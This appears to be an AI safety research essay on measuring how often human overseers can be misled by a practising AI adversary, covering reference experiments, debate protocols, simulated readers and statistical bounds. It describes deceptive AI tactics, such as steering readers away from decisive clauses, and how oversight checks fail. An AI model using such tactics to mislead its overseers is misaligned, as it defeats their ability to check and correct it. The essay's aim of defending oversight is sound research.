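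The Belmont Commission warned against choosing research subjects for their "manipulability" rather than for reasons directly related to the problem under study. In research on manipulation, susceptibility is the problem under study, so a board might accept a sample of people who trust AI systems unusually strongly. Costello and colleagues found that such people moved further in whichever direction the AI system argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. The Commission would not have accepted a sample of people chosen because illness or poverty made them easy to manipulate.

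Early stopping can bias the estimate in either direction. In the earlier example of 100 misleading notes, 9% of the available notes mislead 10% of readers each, 1% mislead 30%, and the rest mislead 2%. If a board ends the search as soon as a note misleads at least 10% of readers, the final note will mislead 12% on average, whereas a long search would reach 30%. Participants may also leave whenever they like, and the estimate will be too high if the suspicious ones are more likely to leave. If 20 of 100 people become suspicious and quit, and 16 of the other 80 fail, the rate among those who finish is 20%, but it would have been 16% if the 20 had stayed and resisted.

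Low stakes are the main reason to think a measured rate could be too high. Someone choosing between invented supplements has little reason to check what an adviser tells her, and she can't look up a product that doesn't exist. The finance studies partly support this. With manipulative tactics, the AI system led 65% of people who began on the other side to switch, compared with 35% for the cards, but the share of people willing to stake their bonus on their final choice rose only from 52% to 62%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since everyone could stake a bonus, including people who had favoured the promoted fund all along. In the policy and health studies, neither version of the AI system had a statistically detectable effect on whether people gave up money.

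Costello and colleagues found a similar contrast when a person's reputation was involved. To avoid causing people to spread conspiracy theories, they asked participants to write mock social media posts and say how likely they would be to share them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief by more than 20 points when they supported a theory, but the proportion of people willing to share a post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Conversations arguing against the theories cut that proportion by about 24 points. People seem to have been more cautious about repeating a claim in public than about believing it.

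A real overseer may also have little at stake personally. She might answer hundreds of small questions a day without being able to tell which ones matter, and a wrong answer about a contract's notice clause, for example, would not affect her immediately. An experiment in which participants have little to lose might therefore resemble her job quite closely.

If low stakes make people easier to mislead, the rate at which participants are misled in a low-stakes experiment isn't a safe lower limit for overseers who have strong reasons to be careful. Paying participants well for correct answers would make the rate a safer lower limit without requiring them to risk their own money. Research ethics also limits these payments, because the Belmont Commission counted an excessive reward as undue influence on a person's decision to take part.

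## Experiments that could establish a lower bound

None of the experiments described so far lets an adversary practise making careful readers answer wrongly until it improves, then tests it on new readers. Such an experiment is feasible. It could use invented contracts, pay readers for correct answers and cost about as much as a medium-sized online survey. It would produce a lower bound, meaning the true failure rate would be at least as high as the rate it measured.

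### What a successful attack proves

Suppose an adversary misleads 15% of a random sample of readers about one harmless question. For that question and that kind of reader, the best-strategy rate and the per-person worst-case rate are then at least 15%, apart from sampling error, because neither can be lower than the rate of any single strategy in the set. This lower bound holds even if the adversary searched poorly, though the true rates would then be higher. A failed attack proves much less, because a better adversary might have succeeded.

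In such an experiment, a harmless wrong answer stands in for a harmful one. The 15% applies to serious questions only if real overseers are no harder to mislead than the participants were, which depends on their training, pay and tools. The real adversary must also be able to do what the experimental one did, including practise on similar people. An AI system that learns from overseers' ratings can practise this way, but a stranger who slips one sentence into a contract may not be able to.

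Finally, readers must not become more careful when a question is serious. A leaf reader often can't tell whether it is, since the notice sentence looks the same whether the contract covers office chairs or hospital generators. But sometimes the question makes this clear, and someone who has to say whether a piece of code turns off an alarm will probably read it more carefully.

Researchers could partly test this assumption by varying the bonus. If 15% of people still fail when a correct answer earns £10 instead of £1, that weakens the argument that higher stakes would protect overseers. If the failure rate falls to 5%, the lower bound for well-motivated overseers is 5% at most.

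### Published proposals

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, urged researchers to study the people who judge AI systems without waiting for the systems to mature. They wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy in debates between AI systems. If experimenters chose debaters at random, the liars might lose only because they hadn't practised lying, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that honesty wins. Irving and Askell therefore proposed training the debaters first, keeping those who won most often, and only then testing the judges. They acknowledged that a better strategy might still exist.

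Language models couldn't argue well enough in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people take the role of the AI systems. But people are poor substitutes for a capable adversary, because they hesitate and may lie badly, either from lack of practice or because they dislike lying. In one game, two players argued about a picture that only they could see. The judge could ask each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which a liar may struggle to do. An AI system doesn't have this trouble, and AI persuaders now do better than champion debaters, so an experimenter can train the adversary directly.

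In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't realize this and never corrected her. In the next debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest debater. Experimenters should therefore check that overseers understand the question before the adversary begins, or they will count confusion as manipulation.

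"Consultancy" is a simpler design than debate, in which a single adviser argues for the right or the wrong answer with equal probability. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which about half of New York University's debate team argued before judges who couldn't see the story under discussion. The judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, though only in one subject area. Consultancy is a better starting point for measuring an overseer's weaknesses because the adversary has no opponent to expose it.

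*Cognitive Science*, the part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on human supervisors, builds on Irving and Askell's ideas. The institute wants to know whether discussion, extra time or help from weaker AI systems reduces people's systematic errors on tasks where the right answer is knowable in principle. It also calls for trials in which people carry out oversight protocols themselves. The agenda mentions earlier trials of this kind at OpenAI, in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

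One item on the institute's agenda comes close to measuring manipulability. It would test whether small changes to the input produce drastically different results when people run a protocol. The agenda does not include measuring how failures increase as an adversary gets more practice. The two kinds of research would complement each other, since researchers could add any of the institute's proposed safeguards to an experiment with a practising adversary and measure how much the failure rate falls.

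### The reference experiment

Researchers recruit adults online and tell them that AI advisers will discuss two invented supply contracts with them, and that some advisers will try to mislead them. Participants agree to this beforehand. A session lasts half an hour and pays £6, plus £1 for each correct answer.

Each contract has 20 clauses. The participant sees one sentence, such as the notice sentence, and must say whether the supplier has to write to the customer before raising the price. She has ten minutes, may open any three other clauses, and can exchange up to six messages with the adviser, which has the whole contract. The correct answer depends on the definition of "Notice", which requires a letter in half of the contracts and only a post on the supplier's website in the others.

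This task meets most of the criteria that Irving and Askell set out. The experimenters know the true answer, the false one is plausible, and the adviser knows more than the participant, who can check some facts but not everything. She could settle the question by opening the definitions. An adversary would have to stop her from doing so, perhaps by sending her to other clauses, or persuade her that the definition means something else.

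Each participant has two advisers, an honest one and the adversary, in random order. Both run on the same language model. A control group of 400 people answers without an adviser.

The adversary has to argue convincingly for the wrong answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) prompted language models to give false but extremely convincing answers, then used another prompt to remove any caveats or admissions that the answer was false. An adversary that talks to people live would need a similar filter on each message before sending it.

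The adversary then practises on 1,000 people, one misleading conversation each. It could spend this budget as follows:

- In the first 400 conversations, it tries 20 different tactics 20 times each.
- In the next 300, it tries the five most successful tactics 60 times each.
- In the last 300, it writes ten new variations on its best tactics and tries each 30 times.

Failures will be rare early on, so the adversary should also learn from smaller effects. If participants rate their confidence before and after the conversation, the adversary can learn which tactics made someone less confident in the right answer, even if she kept that answer. The final score counts only wrong answers, though.

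The researchers save a copy of the adversary, including its instructions and its rule for choosing tactics, after 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 practice conversations. They don't change these copies afterwards. They should use a model whose files they hold, because a company can withdraw a model at any time. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which examines whether people can learn to resist AI persuasion, used GPT-4.1 as the persuader because access to GPT-4.5, the original choice, had ended by the time of the experiment.

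Finally, the researchers randomly assign 1,600 new people to the four saved versions, 400 to each, over the same few days. The adversary practises on 20 contracts and is tested on 20 new ones, so it can't rely on a trick that works with only one document.

An adversary with a budget of 0 still has whatever its model learned from ordinary training and whatever the researchers wrote in its instructions. Most of the published experiments give it nothing more. The adversary may also rehearse against simulated readers. These rehearsals don't count towards the budget, but the researchers should report how many there were.

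### Reading the results

The experiment might produce results like these, which are invented for illustration.

| Practice conversations | Wrong answers among 400 new people | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 6% | 3.7% to 8.3% |
| 10 | 28 | 7% | 4.5% to 9.5% |
| 100 | 44 | 11% | 7.9% to 14.1% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 15% | 11.5% to 18.5% |

The interval for the last row extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 percentage points, on either side of 15%. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or about 1.8 points. If only the lower limit matters, a one-sided calculation can be used instead, and the rate is then at least 12% with 95% confidence.

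If 20 of the 400 people without an adviser (5%) also answered wrongly, the adversary's average effect would be 10 points, with an interval of about 6 to 14. For a lab relying on an amplification tree, the relevant figure is still the 15% error rate with the adversary. Better protection against the adversary could remove about 10 of those 15 points.

Some people will leave before answering. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants this way after pairing them with a persuader. If 421 people started and 21 left, the researchers could assume that all 21 would have answered correctly. The rate would then be 60 out of 421, or 14.3%, and the most suspicious people could not have inflated it by quitting.

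The pattern of failures across contracts matters too. If 20 people read each of 20 test contracts, 60 failures could mean that three readers failed on every contract, or that all 20 failed on three contracts and nobody failed on the other 17. An adversary could exploit the second pattern far more easily, so the researchers should publish the results for each contract.

The 9-point increase (give or take 4) from 0 to 1,000 conversations in the table is clearly greater than chance would produce, but the 4-point increase (give or take 5) from 100 to 1,000 is not. Detecting a 4-point rise reliably would take about 1,100 people in each group. It would also be unsurprising if ten conversations achieved nothing, because an adversary that succeeds 6% of the time has a 54% chance of failing in all of its first ten attempts.

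The table describes only one search, which may have been lucky or unlucky. Running the search five times would show how much the outcome varies, but it would take another 4,000 practice conversations.

The best available evidence suggests that persuasiveness may rise slowly as persuaders are selected more intensively. Before their main experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to persuade a separate group of 2,634, over 9,475 conversations. About a tenth of the competitors went on to the main experiment. They led randomly chosen people by only 2.5 points, and part of that lead may have come from their higher pay and additional practice.

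Feedback helped the elite debaters even less. They could see how much each earlier conversation had changed the other person's mind, but their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant. However, these were people learning to change opinions over a couple of days, whereas an AI system can review 1,000 transcripts in minutes and, in the reference experiment, would learn from clear right and wrong answers.

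### Four variants

Each of the following variants would address something the reference experiment leaves out.

**Several adversaries per person.** The reference experiment measures one strategy at a time, so it gives little information about the per-person worst-case rate. Researchers could train five adversaries separately and have every participant face all five, each on a different contract of equal difficulty. If each adversary misleads 15% of people, the share misled at least once could be from 15% to 75%, depending on how many of the same people they mislead.

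People who face five adversaries also have five chances to make a mistake, so a comparison group should face a single adversary five times on the same contracts. If 40% of each group fails at least once, the extra adversaries misled no additional people. If 55% of the five-adversary group and 30% of the comparison group fail at least once, different strategies mislead different people.

People may be warier by the fifth contract than they were at the first. Rotating the order stops this from favouring any one adversary, and not revealing which advisers lied until the end stops participants from learning along the way. Hackenburg and colleagues had the same problem because many of their participants had several conversations. They adjusted for the number of earlier conversations and checked that their main result held in people's first sessions. They also avoided asking whether people thought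 their partner was an AI system, because the question could have affected later conversations.

If people grow warier, fewer of them will be misled at least once, so the result remains a valid lower bound. Tiredness could raise the share misled. If the adversaries succeed more often in the fifth position than in the first, the researchers should use the combined figure only for overseers who work long sessions.

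Half an hour is too short for trust to develop, so in this variant each person works with one adviser in weekly sessions for eight weeks. The adviser gives honest advice every week except one, which the researchers choose at random. A second group gets a new adviser each week, and the one they meet in the same randomly chosen week misleads them. If the familiar adviser succeeds more often, accumulated trust has made people easier to mislead. If 5% of participants dropped out after each session, only about 279 of 400 would reach the eighth week, so the researchers would need to recruit about 575 to end with 400.

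A test with people who check AI output for a living should let them use the tools they would have at work, including search engines, their own notes and perhaps a second AI system. It should also let them search the whole contract. Akbulut and colleagues kept participants from leaving the browser window, and Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting.

Such people are hard to recruit in large numbers. If nine of 60 raters fail, the 95% confidence interval around 15% runs from 6% to 24%. Giving each rater 20 attacks would produce 1,200 trials, but the interval would shrink less than it would with 1,200 independent trials, because the researchers would mostly be learning more about the same 60 people.

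Irving and Askell suspected that some people judge much better than others, just as some amateur forecasters consistently outperform professionals. They also suspected that training could improve judges further. Researchers could test the first idea by selecting the quarter of raters who did best against one set of adversaries and testing them against new adversaries on a different subject. If their advantage disappeared, screening would give a lab little protection.

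The false answer in the reference experiment is a mistake that a sensible person might make. Researchers could instead write five wrong answers for each contract, ranging from plausible ("the supplier may give notice by email") to absurd ("the customer sets the price"). Other readers would rank them by plausibility, and the adversary would argue for one chosen at random.

If people accept only the most plausible error, the adversary can exploit ambiguity but not much else, and careful wording of leaf questions would help a lot. If 5% accept even the most absurd error, leaf questions that readers can fully check themselves are also at risk. Some of that 5% could be careless clicks, so the group without an adviser must choose from the same list to measure how common those are.

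### Participants who expect deception

Participants who expect deception don't represent shoppers or voters well, but they are in much the same position as overseers. The frequency of deception is less realistic, though. Half of the advisers in the reference experiment are dishonest, whereas an overseer might see one attack among thousands of sound answers. UK AISI warns that people who audit AI systems may find nearly everything they see is fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Participants who expect deception half the time are probably more alert. If so, the experiment understates the danger, and its result is still a valid lower bound.

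Researchers could test rare attacks directly, but this would cost more. If each participant answered 100 questions at two minutes each, and only one question contained an attack, each would work for three hours and 20 minutes. At £12 an hour, 400 participants would cost £16,000.

Suspicion can also make people look better at detecting misleading advice than they are. Suppose one group accepts 95% of honest advice and 15% of misleading advice. Another group, given a sterner warning, accepts 70% of honest advice and 3% of misleading advice. The second group is misled much less often, but it rejects much more honest advice.

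Psychologists separate wariness from skill with a measure called d′. They convert the acceptance rates for good and bad advice into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtract the second from the first. The result is about 2.7 for the first group and 2.4 for the second, so the warning made people more reluctant to accept any advice and slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. The calculation uses data from the honest advisers in the reference experiment.

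The volunteers might differ from overseers in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would not sign up for such conversations may respond differently from those who do. A study that advertises deception may attract people who enjoy spotting tricks. It may also attract people who treat it as a game and don't try hard, although the bonus for correct answers should discourage them.

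### Cost

The reference experiment needs 3,000 people: 1,000 for practice, 1,600 for the tests and 400 without an adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues involved more than twice as many, and paid about £12 an hour to the people their persuaders talked to. At that rate, 3,000 half-hour sessions would cost £18,000, and bonuses would add at most £6,000. Platform fees, staff and computing would be extra.

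Practice with real people becomes expensive at scale. At £6 per conversation before bonuses, 10,000 practice conversations would cost £60,000, and 100,000 would cost £600,000. Matching the 100 million questions in Christiano's proposed test would cost £600 million. Beyond a few tens of thousands of conversations, an adversary would have to practise mainly on simulated readers, with occasional checks on real people.

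Skilled participants also cost more. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour. If expert raters charged the same, one test group of 400 would cost £28,000, more than the whole reference experiment.

### Handling a trained persuader

If the search succeeds, the researchers will have a tested tool for misleading careful people. Training it only on invented contracts limits the immediate danger, but some of its tactics, such as steering a reader away from the one clause that matters, would work just as well with a loan agreement or a safety report.

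Hackenburg and colleagues handled their data carefully. They published their code, 24 example conversations and the data needed to reproduce their results. The UK AI Security Institute's policy didn't allow them to share the remaining transcripts, which often contain personal data. Transcripts labelled with how far each person's opinion moved could also help someone train a more persuasive system. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by contrast, just asks people to use its deceptive answers only for research and not to share them, which relies on the goodwill of whoever has the files.

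For the reference experiment, the researchers could publish the contracts, the failure rates and a general description of the tactics, while keeping the saved adversaries and the labelled conversations private. This secrecy would make the result harder for others to check, but a second laboratory could recruit its own participants and connect them to the adversary on the original team's computers. It could then test the same system without receiving a copy.

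The researchers should also decide in advance when to stop the search. They could end it as soon as a saved version misleads half of a fresh group of 100 people. The 95% interval for that result is about 40% to 60%, which is enough to show that readers in this position need much more protection. Further practice would mainly produce a more dangerous tool. The researchers could still test the final version on 400 new people, and would report how many practice conversations the search took. They should also stop if participants become distressed, which is unlikely with supply contracts but possible if the adversary bullies them.

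Some critics argue that nobody should search for a technique that reliably deceives people, because criminals and propagandists could use it long before everyone else learned to resist it. A milder view is that researchers should record how hard the technique was to find and then destroy it. That would be enough for a lower bound, which needs only the failure rate and the search budget.

However, destroying the technique would rule out one of the main benefits. Some AI safety researchers have proposed training AI systems to deceive people in controlled conditions, then using the tricks that succeed to train both overseers and automatic detectors. The deceiver then has to find new tricks, and the cycle repeats. *Train Yourself as an LLM* takes a gentler approach, in which people play the part of a language model in training. In one stage, they choose whichever of two replies a reward model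 ranked higher, which may help them notice how training can favour persuasive replies.

The reference experiment could test whether either kind of training works, but only if the adversary can adapt to it. Suppose trained overseers fail 5% of the time against the saved adversary and untrained ones fail 15% of the time. The trained group may have learned only that adversary's tactics. A fair test would give the adversary another 1,000 practice conversations with trained people, then test it on 400 more. If the failure rate returns to 15%, the training has only made the adversary practise again, at a cost of about £6,000.

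## What an upper bound would require

Suppose an adversary practises on 1,000 trained overseers, then faces 400 new ones and misleads none of them. This result gives an upper bound only on how often that adversary, with that much practice, would mislead people like those 400. A different adversary, or the same one after ten times as much practice, could succeed more often.

An upper bound is a claim about every strategy within the adversary's limits, including those nobody tried, so failed attacks alone can't establish it. It is still useful to know how strongly failed attacks support a bound, and whether other evidence can cover the untried strategies.

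### How many clean trials a tree needs

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 400 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.75%.

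Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The equivalent question about overseers is how hard the adversary searched.

The 1,000-leaf tree described earlier needs an error rate of about one in 100,000 at each leaf to keep the chance of any wrong leaf to 1%. Showing this takes about 300,000 trials without an error. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or £600,000 at £12 an hour. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of leaves.

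| Leaf questions | Highest acceptable failure rate per leaf | Clean trials needed | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 50 billion |

A large lab could afford the 300,000 trials in the second row, but its overseers probably couldn't pass the test. If their true failure rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, they would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. To have a 90% chance, they would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million. People who clicked the wrong button once in 10,000 answers would produce about 30 failures. Allowing a single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 474,000.

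It also matters who takes the test, because copies of one person fill every position in an amplification tree. Ideally, that person would do all the trials, but this would take her 25 years of full-time work, and she would read differently by the end. If 3,000 people instead did 100 trials each, a clean result would limit the group's average vulnerability. But the rule of three also applies to the number of people, so as many as one person in 1,000 could still be badly vulnerable.

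Engineers have faced the same problem with software. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that if an observer with no prior knowledge of a program watches it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is one half. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first need to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, after 300,000 correct leaf answers there is an even chance of at least one wrong answer in the next 300,000, which is 300 runs of the tree.

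A failure during the test also means that the failure-free run has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a program may introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures gives confidence that it didn't. Retraining overseers after a failure carries the same risk.

Majority voting could reduce the number of trials needed if people's failures were independent. With three people answering each leaf, the majority would then be wrong less than once in 100,000 times as long as each person failed less than about once in 550, which about 1,650 clean trials would show. Software engineers tried a similar idea by having separate teams write different versions of the same program. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments showed some gain in reliability, but much less than independent failures would have given. One reason is that some inputs are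 hard for every version, so a failure in one version makes failures in the others more likely.

### What clean trials don't cover

A test with no failures can still miss a strong strategy if most of the strategies tested are weak. Suppose researchers spread the 300,000 trials evenly over 1,000 strategies and see no failures. The average failure rate across the strategies is then below 1 in 100,000. But each strategy had only 300 trials, so the upper bound for any one of them is 1%. If 999 strategies never worked and one misled 1% of readers, the average would still be 1 in 100,000. An adversary who knew which one worked would use it on every leaf and almost certainly cause at least one wrong answer in every run.

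The limit for a strategy outside the 1,000 is 100%. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software test results predict a program's reliability only if the test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs it will receive in use, and that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. An adversary chooses the overseer's inputs, so he can make them unlike the test inputs.

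### Extrapolating from the strongest attacks

Researchers could also estimate the strength of untried attacks from how the best result improves as they try more. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this for AI models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For example, they wanted to forecast whether any of 100,000 attempts to extract dangerous information from a model would succeed, using a much smaller number that had all failed.

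Their method relies on measuring how close each failed attempt came. A model's replies vary, so a request that it refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer the hundredth time. Jones and colleagues call the share of replies that show the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability, p. They forecast the largest values of p in four steps:

1. Estimate p for every request in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
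3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find the share of requests that score at least as high, S(ψ).
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, and extend it to shares too small for the test to contain.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the magnitude of log p by the same factor.

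The same calculation would work for misleading notes attached to the notice sentence. Suppose the best note in 10 misleads 0.1% of readers and the best in 100 misleads 1%. The natural logarithms of these rates are −6.9 and −4.6, so a tenfold increase in the number of notes multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds. If that pattern holds, the best note in 1,000 would mislead about 4.6% of readers, and the best in 10,000 about 13%.

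| Notes tried | Forecast failure rate under the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 26% |

A researcher who stopped after 100 notes would have seen no rate above 1%, but the pattern already suggests a rate many times higher.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The bell curves that persuasion researchers fit to differences between persuaders could also badly underestimate extremes, because they are fitted to typical cases.

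Applying the method to people would be much harder. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of a particular reply directly from the model. Where they couldn't, they sent each request 100 times, or 500 times when successes were very rare, and the model started afresh each time. A person can't unread a note, so nobody can measure how likely it was to mislead her in particular.

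Researchers could instead show each note to many people, as the example assumes. Showing 1,000 notes to 100 readers each takes 100,000 trials, or nearly 17,000 hours at ten minutes each. Even then, a note that misleads 1% of readers would have a 37% chance of misleading none of its 100 readers. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping requests that look unlikely to rank among the strongest. But in a first screening with 20 readers, 82% of the notes that mislead 1% of readers would mislead no one, and the forecast depends on those notes. The result would also describe the best-strategy rate in a population, not the weak points of any one overseer.

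The forecasts also assume that future attempts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, didn't study adversaries who adapt, and left changes in the source for later work. An optimizer changes the source every time it rewrites its best notes. A forecast based on random changes to pictures, for example, would have missed the much stronger effects that Gaziv and colleagues found by search. So a flat forecast would be weak evidence that an overseer is safe, though a steep one would be a good reason to distrust her.

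### Testing simulated readers

A program that imitates a reader can be reset after every note, and it could read 300,000 notes at far lower cost than people could. An adversary who only wants a lower bound can use a poor imitation, because he will check his best attacks on real people. A poor imitation does much more damage to an upper bound, because an attack that works on people but not on the imitation never appears in the results, and nobody knows to look for it.

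The imitation therefore has to fail wherever a person would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, directly tests something close to this. She took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and compared the user's actual next message with one written by a language model playing the user. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One simulator, based on a GPT model, pushed back after 27.1% of challenges and 27.1% of endorsements.

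The simulator's replies depended much more than people's did on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, the simulator disputed the assistant's position 21% of the time when that position was correct and 49% when it was wrong, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. A simulated reader like this one would object to a lying adviser about twice as often as a person would, so testing a contract adviser on it would understate the adviser's failure rate. Giving the simulator examples of real users' replies didn't solve the problem. However, another GPT-based simulator and two Claude-based ones responded to challenges and endorsements much as real users did. Huang concludes that researchers must check each simulator separately.

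Research on persuasion suggests the same. Wachowiak and colleagues cite findings that language models differ significantly from people in how persuasive they judge a message to be, and that models used in place of human participants are sometimes far more accurate than people.

Individual differences are harder still to reproduce. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) examined whether language models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would, using text those people had written. The models often stayed close to the population average or to their own default assumptions. Their average error could still be low, because most people are near the average. GPT-4 did best, though only for some traits. An overseer's unusual weakness doesn't show up in the average, so a thousand simulated readers who all resembled the typical person could resist every message even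 if 5% of real people fell for all of them.

Some evidence also supports simulation. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), people described themselves and then debated with an AI persuader, which also debated with simulated people built from the same descriptions. A judge model scored the persuader similarly in both cases, though slightly lower with the simulated people (7.50 against 7.85 on one measure). These scores measure the persuader's performance in the conversation, so they don't show whether the same arguments misled both the real people and their simulated counterparts.

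A lab could check its simulator against attacks known to work on people. It would have an adversary practise only on people, collect 300 messages that misled someone, and show them to the simulator. If all 300 also misled the simulator, the rule of three would put its miss rate for attacks of that kind below 1%, with 95% confidence. But an adversary practising on people would find the more common weaknesses first. The danger lies in rare weaknesses that only billions of simulated trials could find, and the 1% bound might not hold for those.

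### Questions short enough to test completely

Extrapolation and simulation both estimate what untried attacks would do. Another approach is to restrict what the overseer may see to a set of inputs small enough to test in full. Christiano proposed his impoverished overseer, who answers only perhaps the billion most common questions, to improve security, but the restriction would also make her manipulability much easier to measure.

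If the permitted questions form a finite list, researchers can ask a person all of them in advance and store her answers. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes such a lookup table as a possible simple core for reasoning, which a large enough tree could consult repeatedly. Because the tree consults the table instead of asking her, an adversary can influence which entries it looks up but can't change the answers.

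If every leaf question had the form "Must the [party] [action] before [event]?", with 100 options for each blank, there would be a million questions. At 30 seconds each, answering them would take about 8,300 hours and cost £100,000 at £12 an hour. Answering 100 million questions would cost £10 million, and a billion would cost £100 million. The reference experiment allows six free-text messages between the adviser and the reader, so there are far more possible conversations than any experiment could test.

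Testing everything the overseer can ever see gives much stronger evidence than testing a random sample of the same size, because it leaves no attack untested. If Christiano's test of 100 million random questions found no attack, it would show at 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 100 million random questions are attacks. But an adversary doesn't choose questions at random, and a single attack outside the sample could be enough for him.

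A complete list of questions works only if the overseer's answer to each one doesn't depend on earlier questions. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages, and an overseer who answers two questions in a row from a list of 100 million could face 10¹⁶ different pairs. A stored table of her answers avoids this problem because it has no memory of earlier questions, but it makes chance errors permanent. If the overseer misreads a question while the researchers are building the table, the tree will get that answer wrong every time, and an adversary who finds the entry can use it repeatedly. Several people should therefore answer each question, and experts should examine any disagreement.

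### A debate protocol that tolerates some errors

Designers could build a protocol that still works when people sometimes fail, instead of trying to show that they almost never do. Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed one in 2025. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. The debate ends in small questions that a person answers. The protocol assumes that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, though nobody knows which ones. If designers know where some of the errors are, they can deal with those separately.

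Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as untrustworthy, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the person's answer with his own. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

Letting Bob mark questions and fill in their answers protects against the person's real errors, because those errors are one of the sets he could mark. If Alice uses them to defend a false statement, Bob can mark exactly those questions, fill in the correct answers and win. If both have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if some argument for her statement would survive any set of errors of the size Bob can mark.

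The protection makes some true statements impossible to defend. Suppose ε is 1%, and Alice correctly claims that the supply contract requires the supplier to write to the customer before raising the price. If her whole case depends on the definition of "Notice", and questions about that definition make up 0.2% of μ, Bob can mark them all and she loses. To win, she would need support from so many other clauses that Bob couldn't mark every question she relies on.

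A commenter raised an extreme version of this problem. Questions about whether one particular computer program will ever stop running are a tiny fraction of all questions about computer programs. So if Bob chooses his rule after seeing the topic, he can mark every question that matters, and Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the person's help.

Nobody could write out a rule that covers every possible question. Hilton and Irving propose saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question separately, resetting it every time. Researchers can check that the copy doesn't mark too many questions by trying it on questions drawn from μ. Hilton and Irving admit that the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

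Measurement becomes easier because ε can be much larger than 1 in 100,000. If the protocol can tolerate 1%, then 300 clean trials are enough. The test could also allow for a few careless clicks. An overseer who made ten mistakes in 2,000 trials would still qualify, because the upper limit on their error rate would be about 0.85%, and the test would take only about 333 hours.

The trials must use questions from the right distribution, however. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Hilton and Irving point out that researchers can draw test questions from those the trained debaters produce. If the debaters then train further, the questions may change, and the researchers would have to test again.

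Another commenter asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions people would answer have no known correct answer. One response was that a team of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide a standard for judging ordinary overseers. Another was to increase ε until the protocol stops being useful, then reduce it slightly. The person who suggested this called it "not amazing". It would show how much error the protocol can tolerate, but not how much people make.

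Comparing an overseer's answers with those of experts works well for contract clauses, but less well where the experts share the overseer's mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes tasks with clear criteria for success from tasks without them, on some of which human judgment is systematically wrong. Its historical example is the aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed must carry light. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would have agreed with an overseer who wrongly said that the aether exists. Judging whether an AI system is safe is also a task of this kind, so ε is hardest to check on some of the questions where labs most need reliable overseers.

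### Measurements and assumptions

Each method combines something researchers can measure with something they have to assume.

| Method | What researchers can measure | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trials | The failure rate under the strategies they tried | Untried strategies work no better |
| Extrapolation | How the strongest results grow as they try more | The growth continues, and the adversary's messages come from the same source |
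| Simulated readers | How often the simulated reader fails | People have no weakness that the simulated reader lacks |
| A complete list | Every answer the overseer gives | The people checking the answers are right |
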